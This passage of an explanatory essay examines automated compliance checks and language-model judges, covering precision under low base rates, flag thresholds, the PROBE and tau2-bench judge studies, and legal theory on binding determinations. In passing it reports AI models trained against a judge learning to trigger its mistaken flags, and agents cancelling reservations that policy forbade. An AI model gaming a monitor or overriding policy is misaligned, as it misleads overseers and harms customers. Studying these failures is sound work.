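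Tao and colleagues did not see any of the 12 tools test whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion. Users must therefore do much of the interpretation they wanted help with. A question's wording can also misstate the law. One checker asks whether a product uses "real-time biometric identification" and treats a yes as a banned practice. The ban concerns police use in public places, as another checker's question makes clear. A private company that truthfully answered yes to the broader question would be wrongly told that its product was illegal. One chatbot gave opposite answers about the same product when its underlying language model changed.

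The reports were also vague, with a hedging word such as "may" or "likely" in an average of 65% of their sentences. Only four of the eight questionnaire tools established whether the user had made the system or was a customer using it, although the two have different duties. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance" and advise firms to use the tools for orientation, not as evidence.

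That advice seems right, but the study doesn't show how often the checkers are wrong, because it didn't establish the correct legal answer for every case. Some of the hedging is also appropriate, since a tool should flag missing facts. A tool built only to classify products has arguably done its job once it gives the category, but there is a danger that a firm will file the classification as proof that it has met its duties.

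### Base rates and precision

Even a check whose proxy fits the policy well can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a company checks 100,000 expense claims, of which 500 breach the policy. The check catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant claims, so it produces 450 correct flags and 4,975 wrong ones.

- Of the 500 breaches, it flags 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 99,500 compliant claims, it flags 4,975.
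- It therefore raises 5,425 flags, and 450 ÷ 5,425 is 8.3%.

That 8.3% is the check's precision, the share of flagged cases that really breach the policy. Eleven out of 12 flagged employees have done nothing wrong, even though the software catches 90% of breaches. Compliant claims outnumber breaches by 199 to one, so a small error rate among compliant claims produces more flags than the breaches do.

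Precision is bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, c is the share of breaches that the check catches, and f is the share of compliant cases it wrongly flags. In the table, the check stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Breaches per 100,000 cases | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Breaches among the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 10 |
| 500 | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% | 50 |
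| 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 26.9% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 5,000 |

Software that is precise in a trial where half the cases are breaches can be much less precise in an office where hardly anyone breaks the rules. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of breaches in the cases tested. Precision will also fall if the policy works and fewer people breach it, even if the software doesn't change.

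In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) trained a model to find the roughly 0.6% of contract clauses that are relevant to a given compliance rule. In the setting designed to miss as few as possible, the model found 97.5% of them, and 17.4% of the clauses it flagged were relevant. Its overall accuracy was 97.0%, lower than the 99.4% that a program would achieve by flagging nothing and missing every relevant clause.

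If SASSA's worst estimate is right, its 2020 match against the unemployment insurance database had a precision of about 15%. The wrong refusals came from outdated database entries. A check that errs at random might clear the same person the next month, but an outdated entry produces the same refusal every month until somebody corrects it.

### Setting the threshold

The company must also decide how high a statistical score must be before the software raises a flag. Suppose the invented company's model gives each supplier dinner a probability p of breaching the gift rule, and the probabilities are accurate, so that one in ten of the dinners scored at 10% is a breach. Let W be the harm from wrongly flagging a permitted dinner and M the harm from missing a breach.

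A flag costs (1 − p) × W on average, because 1 − p is the chance that the dinner was permitted. Letting the dinner through costs p × M on average. The company should therefore flag the dinner when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose a missed breach costs the company €180. If a wrong flag costs €20, because the employee just has to explain the dinner in an email, the threshold should be 20 ÷ (20 + 180), or 10%. If every flag automatically puts a warning in the employee's file, a wrong one might cost €720 in appeals and lost goodwill. The threshold should then be 720 ÷ (720 + 180), or 80%.

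The right threshold depends on what happens after the flag. A company might flag any case with at least a 10% chance of being a violation when an officer reads every explanation, and later save time by letting flags trigger warnings directly. Unless it also raises the threshold, it will discipline some people who are 90% likely to be innocent.

Using the formula requires a policy decision about how bad each kind of mistake is. A welfare agency would have to decide how much worse it is to refuse a hungry person who qualifies than to pay R370 to someone who doesn't. If it is four times worse, the agency should refuse only when the chance that the applicant is ineligible exceeds 80%. A statistician can calculate that threshold but has no special authority to choose the ratio.

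An organisation can also use two thresholds and send the cases between them to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs the invented company €36 and, generously, that the reviewer is always right. Passing a dinner automatically is cheaper than reviewing it when p × €180 is below €36, so when p is below 20%. An automatic warning is cheaper than a review when (1 − p) × €720 is below €36, so when p is above 95%. Dinners with p from 20% to 95% should go to the reviewer. This band narrows as reviews become more expensive and disappears at €144 per review, when both thresholds are 80%.

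Atri tested a band of this kind, tuning the thresholds on one set of contract clauses so that the model decided as many as possible by itself with an error rate of no more than 2%. On new clauses, the high-recall model decided 96.6% by itself and got 3.18% of those wrong, above the limit. Without the band, its error rate would have been 3.02%. Atri acknowledges that the band did not reduce errors overall and presents it as a baseline for later work. Organisations that promise a maximum error rate should evidently measure it on cases they did not use to choose the thresholds.

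The experiment also points to a limit of review bands. They send human reviewers the cases with middle scores, which need not be the cases the check gets wrong. The applicant who collected R2,400 for a funeral is far above the R624 limit, so if SASSA sent only totals between R500 and R750 to an official, her refusal would still be automatic. To catch this mistake, the agency would have to review some of the clear refusals or let her explain the money.

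### What a pass proves

In the worked example with 500 breaches, 94,575 claims pass and 50 of them are breaches. A pass is useful evidence because it reduces the chance of a breach from one in 200 to about one in 1,900. An auditor with limited time would be right to check other claims first.

To make that calculation, however, the company must know that the check misses 10% of breaches, which it can learn only by investigating some of the claims that passed. Many organisations investigate only the claims that the software flags, so they learn a lot about false flags but almost nothing about missed breaches. Checking a small random sample of passed claims would help, but with one breach in 1,900, the company would need to examine thousands to find even a few. Planting known breaches in the data takes less work, but it tests only for the kinds of breach that someone has thought of.

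A pass on South Africa's bank check can reveal little about an applicant's income, for reasons unrelated to error rates. Under the South African Government's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022), an applicant with more than one bank account meets the means test if each account, assessed individually, is below the limit. Someone who receives wages of R600 into each of two accounts therefore passes, and the pass is legally correct even though the person's total income of R1,200 a month is almost twice the limit. An applicant with one account who earns R3,000 a month in cash and never deposits it also passes, but no regulation makes that pass correct.

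A pass shows that the data met the coded condition when the test ran. If a policy requires a storage volume to be encrypted, that may be nearly all anyone wants to know until somebody changes the setting. A pass isn't enough to show compliance with the gift rule, because the software has no data on a dinner that nobody recorded.

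## How well language models judge compliance with a written policy

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to read a policy and a case and say whether the case complies. Its answer is still an indicator, but the judge receives the policy's own words, such as "gift" and "worth" in the gift rule, so nobody has to replace them with a proxy.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used such a judge to assess an AI assistant that books flights. The judge's prompt contained the text of one policy, part of a conversation with a customer and a record of the assistant's actions in the booking system. The judge had to return VIOLATION or NO_VIOLATION, followed by a one-sentence explanation. A judge with a similar prompt could assess the raffle prize or the tea set, which the company's programmers never considered, and the company could change the test by editing a sentence.

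Somebody has to decide what goes into the file that a language model judges, even though the model seems to do a compliance officer's work by reading the rule and the file. In the main experiment in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave judges only the first 600 characters of each database result and removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Each judge ruled twice on every case, and Im counted the result as a pass if the two rulings differed. Programmers make the same kinds of choices when they build a €50 check.

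### The 121 false flags in PROBE

The flight-booking assistant in PROBE had to follow 20 policies. Ordinary code could test 16 of them, such as a ban on booking certain destinations. Mishra and colleagues used an LLM judge for the other four, which required the assistant to mention premium options when available, suggest a return ticket when the customer might want one, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and keep internal pricing codes secret.

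Two people then labelled 208 instances of these four policies and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs on the other 207.

| | People found a breach | People found no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a breach | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge reported no breach | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge flagged 77% of the instances, and the people flagged 20%. Its precision was 38 ÷ 159, or 24%, and its recall, the share of real breaches that it caught, was 38 ÷ 42, or 90%. For comparison, a program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. A flag from this judge raised the chance of a breach only from 20% to 24%. A pass was more informative, because it lowered the chance to 4 in 48, or 8%.

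Overall, the judge agreed with the people on 82 of 207 instances, or 40%. Given how often each found a breach, they would have agreed on about 34% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's kappa against the people was (0.396 − 0.341) ÷ (1 − 0.341), or about 0.08. The two people scored 0.985 against each other.

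Precision was 65% for the policy on mentioning premium options, 18% for internal pricing and 12% for return tickets. Every flag was wrong for confirmation, one of the policies that Mishra and colleagues rated as critical. The assistant rarely booked or changed anything in these conversations, so it hardly ever had anything to confirm.

Running the judge again would not have exposed the problem, because repeated calls gave the same label more than 90% of the time in a separate test on 50 conversations. Mishra and colleagues were also training models to pose as customers and provoke breaches, and rewarded them partly for the judge's flags, so a mistaken flag could earn a reward. Under one training method, flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed test confirmed none of them.

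Both annotators had co-written the paper, so they presumably knew what each policy was meant to require. The sample may also have been unusually hard for the judge if it included conversations from models that had learned to trigger its flags. Still, the questions were simple and the two annotators almost never disagreed on them, yet the judge got most of them wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge, calibrated against human labels, might find breaches that fixed tests miss.

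### Airline and retail conversations

Im gave judges a more demanding task, using conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a long written policy. Im collected 2,160 conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's data or leave it alone. The table shows each method's agreement with the final human labels on policy compliance, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

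| Method | Agreement on policy compliance |
|---|---|
| Always answer "compliant" | 0.688 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, without the policy | 0.667 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 0.666 |
| The benchmark's own answer key | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 0.599 |
| A simple rule-based check | 0.595 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0.460 |

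No method scored higher than always answering "compliant", which would never catch a breach. With only 120 labelled conversations, most of the differences are too small to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for always answering "compliant" runs from 0.591 to 0.776, and Im declines to rank the methods on this question. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy did, however, score significantly lower than the answer key.

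In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed data when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy, and giving it complete transcripts barely helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger reasoning model, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But the policy made Sol stricter without making it better at telling good conduct from bad. With the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had judged correct in every respect, compared with 11 without it.

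The rule-based check caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. It compared whether a task called for a change with whether one occurred, which required an answer key for each task. A company won't have such a key for next month's expense claims. The check also could not verify that a permitted change had the right content.

The study may have made the judges look worse because each returned a single pass or fail for the whole conversation, and Im compared that verdict with all three human labels. A judge that failed an agent for serving a customer badly would count as wrong about the policy if the agent had broken no rule. An organisation that wants to know about policy compliance should ask the judge about it separately, preferably one clause at a time.

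### Scoring a judge when people disagree

Im's two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in 65% of the conversations. They then met and decided to count a conversation as compliant if it ended in a state the policy allowed, even if the agent had broken a rule and then corrected the mistake. After they separately relabelled all the conversations, agreement rose to 74%.

Kappa barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators answered "compliant" more often under the looser criterion, so they would have agreed more often by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%, which accounts for the whole improvement in raw agreement. The annotators settled on a criterion at the meeting but still applied it differently. The looser criterion may also explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's strictness, because a judge that reads the policy as forbidding each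 misstep will fail an agent that the annotators excused.

Disagreement between annotators limits how high a judge can score. When two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, a judge can match only one of them. Im's annotators differed on 26% of conversations, so no judge's average agreement with the pair could exceed 87% (74% plus half of 26%). The annotators settled their remaining differences at a further meeting, which produced Im's final labels. A judge could in theory match those labels perfectly, but on the disputed cases it would be matching the outcome of a discussion that might have gone the other way. The guide dog in the restaurant is an extreme case, because participants split about evenly between the two verdicts.

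The annotators in PROBE had an easier task than Im's. They considered one policy at a time and answered questions such as whether the assistant had mentioned an upgrade. Im and a colleague who had not helped design the study had to apply an entire policy document to an entire conversation, and then decide whether a corrected mistake still counted. Near-perfect agreement between a project's two authors shows that they understood the policies the same way, but an outside reader might not.

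Human disagreement can't explain the PROBE judge's low score, because there was almost none. But in Im's study, it is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from the judges' errors and how much from the question being unsettled, except on the forbidden changes, where the judges clearly failed.

Another solution is to average many people's answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The study treats the judges' average sentence as a conservative benchmark for accuracy. Averaging evens out individual quirks, but the result still describes what judges do, which may differ from what the law requires.

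### Where policy-reading models do well

Models did much better in *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well they check users' messages to an AI system against policies supplied with each message. The policies came from subject categories that the researchers had kept out of the training of their own model, AdaGuard. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over breaches and compliant cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy as input, scored 86.7%. Google's Gemma 4, with no special training for the task, scored 88.8%, and AdaGuard, a much smaller model, scored 88.2%. By the same formula, the PROBE judge would score about 40%.

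Kazemi Rad and colleagues generated the test policies and verdicts with language models and had people check their quality. They acknowledge that AdaGuard's training data came from the same process, so the scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and Gemma are better evidence. More computing doesn't always improve the score. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard took 63 seconds per case instead of eight, and its score fell to 77.7%.

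The averages don't show how much performance differs between easy and hard cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues called a case hard when several models tended to disagree about it. When scored policy by policy, AdaGuard reached 90.0% on the easy cases and 63.5% on the hard ones. An organisation could reasonably let such a model clear the easy cases, but it would need a way to recognise the hard ones in advance.

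PACE, which compares an organisation's security policies with a list of controls, also largely matched the judgments of human experts. Saha and Shukla had two security researchers assess 1,007 controls at each of two organisations, and PACE achieved F1 scores of 88.5% and 82.3% against the researchers' agreed labels. The kappas between the two researchers were 0.76 and 0.71, usually considered substantial agreement, and they disagreed mainly over whether coverage was full or partial.

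These tasks are probably easier for a language model than Im's because the evidence is all in the text. The model only has to check whether a message asks for forbidden help, or whether a security policy names the person responsible for reviewing accounts. To judge an airline agent, a model has to follow a sequence of events, work out what the policy allowed at each point and notice when a required step did not happen. Most workplace conduct is closer to the airline case. Whether the dinner broke the gift rule may depend on an earlier event, such as the employee asking a manager for permission.

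### Models and judges on questions of law

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges.

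In another experiment, AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report of a lecture by Posner, the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

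Human judgment is an imperfect standard in other ways too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that judges imposed longer sentences on juveniles in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Another study found that parole decisions grew less favourable during a session and recovered after meal breaks, although later researchers questioned that analysis. Hunger does not affect a model's judgments, and a company with 40 compliance officers might value that.

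Posner nevertheless doubts that the models' consistency makes them better judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. Someone who applied the gift rule rigidly would find that the employee broke it by accepting a birthday present from their mother. Counting any other answer as an error in an experiment presupposes an answer to Schauer's question of whether officials may depart from a rule's words.

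Critics of using language models to interpret law have found more basic failures. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tests whether models can judge how an ordinary English speaker would apply a legal text to a set of facts. Changing only the format of the question could completely change a model's answer, and the models' answers correlated weakly to moderately with people's.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several models sat the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting details such as dates and parties. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72% and legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate. The examiners said the most advanced models' judgments could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, but one warned that they stop looking legitimate when read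 carefully.

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because Posner and Saran tested whether a model would follow a precedent it was given, while the Polish exam required candidates to develop the reasoning themselves. Models appear to do best when a clear rule determines the answer, and worse when the dispute is about what the rule means.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the best current systems, so their exam marks are weak evidence of how well a new model would do. In Im's comparison, when models judged without the policy whether the agent had handled the request correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people on 74% of conversations, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1 mini. It showed no such gain on policy compliance. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model should therefore test the new one, which may make the opposite mistakes.

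### Prediction, interpretation and authority

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes a group of scholars, judges and lawyers who think models are already "good enough" for judges to consider using them for interpretive work in real cases. The standard for "good enough" depends on whether someone claims that the model predicts what human reviewers would say, that it interprets the policy correctly, or that its verdict settles the case.

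High agreement with reviewers directly supports the claim that a model can predict their decisions. *Generative Gap Filling* cites several recent papers in which models accurately simulated human answers to legal tasks, although *Not ready for the bench* suggests otherwise. The decisions being predicted can also be those of one particular reviewer. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports Posner's observation that a more structured marking scheme brings a model closer to an individual professor's approach. A company could use a model of one officer's decisions to find cases where that officer has departed from their own past practice and ask for a second look.

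A model can predict people's decisions accurately and still misinterpret the policy. If two professors mark differently, two models could each predict one of them perfectly and disagree about the same exam paper. A model trained on the past decisions of South Africa's grant agency would have matched the agency's records almost perfectly, and it would have learned to refuse the applicant who collected money for a funeral. The High Court held that the agency had misread "income" in the regulations, so the model would have misapplied them too.

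Accuracy can still be good evidence of correct interpretation if the labels are reliable. When careful reviewers independently agree that a €500 watch breaches the gift rule, a model that classifies it as compliant has almost certainly misread the rule. The evidence is much weaker in the borderline cases Hart called the penumbra, where reviewers may disagree or share a mistake. In those cases, someone has to examine the arguments for each reading of the rule rather than rely on an accuracy score.

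Models can make this step of interpretation easy to overlook. A model that reports a breach in the raffle case has applied one meaning of "gift" rather than another, even if its prose sounds impersonal. Coan and Surden (2025) compare the apparent neutrality of legal analysis by language models with the hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging.

A model's accuracy, however high, doesn't make its verdicts binding. A colleague who has been right about the gift rule a thousand times still can't put a warning in anyone's file. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a law, ought to welcome machine judges that read texts better than people do. He imagines a new country where a model called Judge.AI decides cases, but even there the model has power because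 the state gave it the job. Whether greater accuracy would justify giving a machine that job is a separate question.

### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

Posner doubts that the reasons models state actually motivate their decisions, though an LLM judge's explanation can look like the reasons a compliance officer gives for a finding. In PROBE, the order of the output is enough to raise that doubt, because the judge had to write its label before its one-sentence explanation. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the explanation could not have influenced the label.

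Other judges write their reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can affect it. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared AdaGuard's verdicts with and without written reasoning on cases where the model had chosen to reason. Towards the end of training, the verdict was wrong without reasoning but right with it in about 23% of these cases, and the reverse was true in about 17%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question even without reasoning. The comparison also can't show that the particular reason the model wrote caused the change.

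A company can test whether the reason a language model gives for a verdict is what produced it. If the model's explanation for labelling a dinner a breach is that the supplier paid €80, the company can change the amount to €30, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the verdict is still "breach", something other than the amount was enough to produce it. The company could then change the supplier's name or the employee's job title to look for the cause.

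People also give reasons that differ from their motives. Posner notes that the way courts justify decisions in public differs from the way judges reach them, and that models learn mostly from the public justifications. The federal judges who were moved by a sympathetic defendant probably would not have said so in an opinion.

A judge's stated reason is useful even if it did not cause the verdict, because a reviewer can check it against the file. If the PROBE judge reports that the assistant changed a booking without confirmation, but the booking record shows no change, the reviewer can reject the flag without knowing what produced it. This check takes a minute, but it works only if the reviewer opens the record instead of trusting a well-written explanation.

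## What makes a determination binding

A determination is binding because it changes what people must, may or can do. A flag does not do this by itself, even when it is right. Suppose that, under the disciplinary procedure, an employee found in breach must repay the money, may not attend supplier events for six months and can appeal within 14 days. These terms apply to the employee once the compliance officer finds that the €80 dinner broke the gift rule. None of them applied before the finding, although the dinner had already taken place.

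### Verdicts and two kinds of authority

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "verdictives" for utterances that deliver a finding on evidence, such as a jury's "guilty" or an umpire's "out". When a cricket umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out and must leave the field, but spectators can sensibly call it a bad decision if the evidence doesn't support it. Austin put fines, dismissals and warnings in a separate class, "exercitives", because a person who issues one is exercising a power. The compliance officer's letter contains both a finding and a warning.

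A spectator with a better view than the umpire may be right that a batsman is out, but the batsman doesn't have to leave on the spectator's word. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between theoretical and practical authority explains why. A theoretical authority, such as a good doctor, gives people reasons to believe something, which they weigh with whatever else they know. A practical authority's ruling gives them a reason to act that replaces at least some of the reasons they would otherwise have acted on. Raz gives the example of an arbitrator, whose ruling would be pointless if the parties could reopen the argument whenever they thought it mistaken.

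*The Government is not the same as us* (Boughey, 2026) compares a passer-by who tells a stranger to stop smoking with a uniformed police officer who says the same thing. The passer-by may be right about the harm but has no authority over the smoker, while the officer's words carry much more weight.

An accurate indicator resembles a theoretical authority. If the €50 check has been right 99 times in 100, the officer has a strong reason to believe its next flag. Raz also thought that practical authority is legitimate when people act better by following it than by relying on their own judgement, so accuracy can be a reason to make a system's output binding. But someone entitled to make the output binding still has to do so, as Major League Baseball did with its cameras.

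### A final ruling can still be wrong

In chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described a game in which the players first keep score themselves using a scoring rule, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. After that, the players' own statements about the score have no official effect. The scorer still has a duty to apply the same scoring rule, so a ruling can be mistaken even though it is final.

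Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Players in that game could not complain that a score was wrong, nor could the scorer try to get it right. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart denied that judges' discretion turns adjudication into a game of scorer's discretion.

Hart argued that the two games differ in practice even if nobody can overturn the scorer, because players and scorer still use the rule as a standard, and that occasional mistakes leave the game intact. If the scorer regularly ignored the rule and the players went along with it, they would eventually be playing a different game.

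A company can make its €50 check authoritative in two ways. It can announce that the check's result stands unless an officer overturns it on appeal, which makes the result final for now. Or it can amend the rule so that a gift breaches it if and only if the software flags the gift, which makes the result correct by definition.

Under the first arrangement, an employee can object that someone typed €80 instead of €30. This objection has no force under the second arrangement, where only the recorded figure matters. Accepting a €500 watch then complies with the rule if nobody records it, and a software update can change what staff may accept even if the programmer only meant to fix a bug. Only the second arrangement abolishes the written policy, because the sentence about gifts no longer decides any case.

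Few organisations would announce that an automated check's result is correct by definition, but they can come close to this by closing every route for correcting a mistake. South Africa's grant rules came close to this for an applicant who had collected money for a funeral, because her income was in practice whatever the bank check counted. But the written definition of income was still law, so the High Court could hold that the check had misapplied it.

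### Electronic line calls and cricket's umpire's call

At tennis tournaments with live electronic line calling, a camera system calls balls out. Players cannot challenge its calls, so they are final even when they are wrong. At the Madrid Open in 2025, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark on the clay that seemed to contradict a call. The call stood, and the umpire gave him a warning for taking the picture. Marks on clay can mislead, so the photograph did not prove the system wrong, but people could still understand his claim that a final call was mistaken.

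Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an automated line-calling system in 2025. In a fourth-round match that July, its operators mistakenly switched off part of the system for one game. Sonay Kartal hit a ball long on a point that would have won the game for Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, but the system made no call. Under the rules, the umpire had to make the call if the system failed, or order a replay if unable to tell where the ball had landed. The umpire ordered a replay, and Kartal won the point and then the game, although Pavlyuchenkova won the match. Wimbledon apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking.

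With the system off, the players heard the same silence as when a ball lands in. A rule that made the system correct by definition would have counted Kartal's shot as in. Tennis had a fallback because a ball that lands beyond the line is out whether or not a machine calls it. But the fallback produced a wrong final result, since Pavlyuchenkova had already won the game under the rule about lines.

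Cricket gives the human umpire's decision more weight. A batsman can be out leg before wicket (LBW) if his leg stops a ball that would otherwise have hit the stumps. When a team asks for a review, a tracking system predicts where the ball would have gone. If the prediction is close, the umpire's original decision stands, which is called "umpire's call". The table assumes that the delivery meets all the other conditions for LBW.

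| Tracker's prediction | Umpire had said "out" | Umpire had said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| The ball misses the stumps | Not out | Not out |
| Less than half of the ball hits them | Out | Not out |
| At least half of the ball hits them | Out | Out |

In the middle row, two identical deliveries can have opposite results. Some players have argued that any predicted contact should be out, which would be more consistent but would treat an uncertain prediction as a measurement. The current rule resembles a review band with two thresholds, except that the umpire decides before seeing the tracker's output, so the human judgement is separate evidence.

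An umpire's authority also depends on the rules. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* describes an umpire who sees a ball strike the batsman's leg and carry to the wicketkeeper, who catches it. The batsman is out caught if the ball touched the bat first, and out LBW if it did not. The umpire is certain that the batsman is out under one of these laws but cannot tell which, and so cannot give him out under either. A compliance officer could face the same difficulty with an employee's 95% risk score. The score may be good evidence that the employee broke some rule, but a finding has to identify which one.

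### Conditions for a valid determination

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, sets out what an official needs to make a valid determination. Private employers answer mainly to contract and employment law, though a sound disciplinary procedure would meet similar conditions. Australia is a useful example because its courts and parliament have both dealt with automated decisions.

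A determination is binding only if whoever makes it has the power to decide. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. If software only recommends a decision or summarises a file, the official still holds the power to decide. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, count 46 provisions in Australian statutes that, by 2024, allowed computers to make decisions.

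A person who holds a power can usually delegate it only if the law permits, and the delegate must stay within the limits of that power. A program cannot be held responsible for a decision as a delegate can, so Australian statutes typically treat the computer's decision as the decision of a minister, a chief executive or another named office. The OPC guidance requires statutes to name the office so that someone has ultimate responsibility.

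An official with discretion must also use it. The guidance warns that an automated system can fetter discretion by rigidly applying fixed criteria to decisions that depend on the merits of each case. An authority may still set thresholds. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The board refused the company a grant because board policy excluded items costing less than £25. Britain's House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it will still listen to anyone with something new to say.

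The gift rule gives the officer no discretion over the €50 limit, so applying the limit strictly takes none away. But a system that automatically issued a warning for every breach would remove the officer's choice of sanction, and no one could take into account that an employee had accepted a tea set out of politeness.

The decision-maker must consider every factor the policy makes relevant and no others. Under Australia's *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, as it stood in October 2023, grounds for challenging a decision include failing to consider a relevant factor and applying a policy without regard to the merits of the case. Automated systems can fail to meet these requirements when the law changes and nobody updates the software. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 ombudsman's report, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", which found that a government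 department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support.

Many decision-makers must also give reasons, which a status of NON-COMPLIANT alone does not do. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits work injury claim to tribunal due to inadequate reasons* describes a case in which a tribunal had to decide whether a worker still suffered from a back injury. The court set aside the tribunal's decision because the tribunal had not explained why it preferred one side's medical experts.

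A determination that fails one of these conditions may still have practical effect until a court sets it aside. The recipient therefore can't safely ignore an invalid decision, and needs to know whether a letter contains a decision at all.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed $1,156,788, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The law allowed this if the decision-maker was satisfied, for example, that special circumstances made it fair and reasonable.

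The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He spoke to Pintarich, who asked for the arrangement in writing so that he could take it to his bank. Celantano thought they had agreed that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Celantano entered some details into a template, and the system produced and sent a letter that he did not read. The letter stated that the office would accept payment of $839,115 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. The amount was about $318,000 less than the office had told Pintarich he owed.

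Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in 2016 it waived only part of that interest. He argued that the letter had already decided the matter and that the office had no power to decide it again.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed with Pintarich that the tax office's letter offered to accept $839,115 for his whole debt, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano, the tax officer involved, had not thought he was allowed to waive so much, because an internal policy limited officers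 at his level to $75,000, although his legal authority had no limit.

The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and could make official letters less reliable. They thought such cases would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a conclusion someone had reached.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had authority and was doing his assigned job, and nothing in the letter would have warned Pintarich of a mistake. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, it would still have been a decision. He also doubted that such cases would remain rare, because computers were making more decisions without human thought.

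In the majority's favour, Parliament allowed the office to waive interest only after someone had considered the legal criteria, and nobody had. If a template can waive $318,000 by accident, its wording has replaced the written policy. However, the majority's test makes the effect of a letter depend on what happened in an officer's mind, which the recipient cannot see. The best evidence of that usually comes from an employee of the agency that wants to withdraw the letter. The test would also mean that a fully automated system makes no decisions unless a statute provides otherwise. The majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue, which leaves some room for a different answer on automated systems.

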